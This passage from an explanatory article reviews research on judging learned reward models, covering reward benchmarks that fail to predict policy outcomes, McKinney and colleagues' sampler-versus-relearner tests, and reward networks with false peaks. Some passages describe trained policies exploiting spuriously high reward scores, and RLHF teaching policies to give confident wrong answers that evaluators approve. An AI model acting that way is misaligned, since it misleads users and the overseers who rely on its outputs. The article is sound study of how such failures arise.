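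The studies also differ in how they measure success. *RewardBench 2* grades policies mostly on tasks with checkable answers, whereas Shang and colleagues use ArmoRM's scores, which could penalise a reward model for being better than ArmoRM. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B has the highest official benchmark score of the 13 reward models but ranked between tenth and twelfth for all four language models. Training with it may have improved the policies in ways that ArmoRM's scores miss. To check this, Shang and colleagues had a GPT model compare answers from before and after training, and they used the Skywork model as the true reward for one language model. Harm-aware accuracy still predicted better than ordinary accuracy in both checks, but they did not repeat the comparison with RewardBench 2 accuracy.

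Shang and colleagues attribute the poor predictions to the benchmark's prompts, which differ from the ones they trained on. The evidence supports this, since accuracy on the training prompts predicted policy behaviour better for all four language models, and Wen and colleagues found the same effect under PPO when they rewrote prompts. But matching the prompts only raised the correlations to between −0.21 and 0.34, so the mismatch explains at most part of the problem.

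Lineage may be another part of the explanation. GRM-Llama3.2-3B, a reward model from the same family as the two Llama policies, produced the largest gains for both. But it also produced the largest gain for Qwen, which belongs to a different family, and a Skywork model built on Llama 3.2 1B ranked only fourth or fifth for the Llama policies.

### A reward that works only once

All these studies train a policy on a finished reward model. In some methods, the reward model and a policy learn together. The policy produces trajectories, people compare them, the reward model learns from the comparisons, and the policy trains on the updated reward. Researchers using these methods usually judge the reward by how well that policy does.

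In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) apply the test that exposed the faulty AIRL rewards in the maze. They freeze the learned reward, train a new policy on it from scratch and measure that policy by the true reward. They call the original policy the *sampler* and the new one the *relearner*.

One experiment in HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, varied the sampler's total training from 1 million to 8 million steps while keeping the number of comparisons the same. It used ten learned reward functions per setting and five relearners per reward function. Longer training between rounds of comparisons made the samplers better and the relearners worse, so someone judging the reward functions by the samplers' performance would have picked the wrong setting.

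One possible reason is that, with 8 million steps, nearly all the recorded comparisons showed a robot that already ran well. The reward model therefore saw little of the behaviour between falling over and running, which is where a new policy has to begin. McKinney and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis, but longer training did not noticeably cause more failures in their small grid worlds.

Learned rewards failed in another way in one of those grid worlds, where an agent earns reward for staying in the inner of two rooms joined by a doorway. The samplers spent most of their time in the inner room, so the reward networks had little data about the outer room and sometimes gave very high scores to places in it. Some relearners went to those places and earned almost no true reward. Averaging five reward networks smoothed out the falsely high scores, and every relearner then did at least as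 well as its sampler. The samplers performed about the same with one network as with five.

A static test that scored every square of the grid would have found the false peaks, but one that used only the sampler's later recordings would have missed them. If others will reuse a reward, its test data should therefore include the poor behaviour of a policy early in training. An engineer who needs only the original policy can keep it and discard the reward, though McKinney and colleagues argue that such a method has learned a policy rather than a reward function.

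### What the trained policy reveals about the reward

These results support Shang and colleagues' conclusion that how well a reward function works for training depends on the policy being trained. InternLM2-1.8B-reward was the best choice for one language model but ruined two others. Harm-aware accuracy and Luo and colleagues' check both take the policy into account by using samples from the starting policy.

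But a trained policy's behaviour is also unreliable evidence of a reward function's quality, as the false negatives described earlier show. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) adds that nobody knows which training choices, such as the algorithm or the computing budget, matter most. Results also vary between runs. When Shang and colleagues trained the smaller Llama model on InternLM2-1.8B-reward with a second set of prompts, the true reward changed by −0.69 on average over three runs, with a standard deviation of 0.92. That spread is larger than the average change, so a single run could have been misleading.

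The same paper points out that human approval usually provides the data for the reward model and is also used to evaluate the policy. If people approve of confident answers that are wrong, the reward model learns to score such answers highly, the policy learns to write them, and the evaluators approve again. Training and judging more policies in this way would not expose the error, but checking the reward model's scores against facts could.

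Beneficial errors are a further complication, because a wrong score can help a policy do well. The reward that gave the mediocre answer −1 trained the simulated policy faster than the true reward did. If that reward were used to filter existing answers, it would rank the mediocre answer no higher than the worst ones, and a pairwise test would correctly penalise the reward for this. The error may not matter to an engineer with one policy and one training procedure. Someone who plans to reuse the function with another policy, or to filter data with it, needs the scores themselves to be right, and a successful training run is weak evidence that they are.
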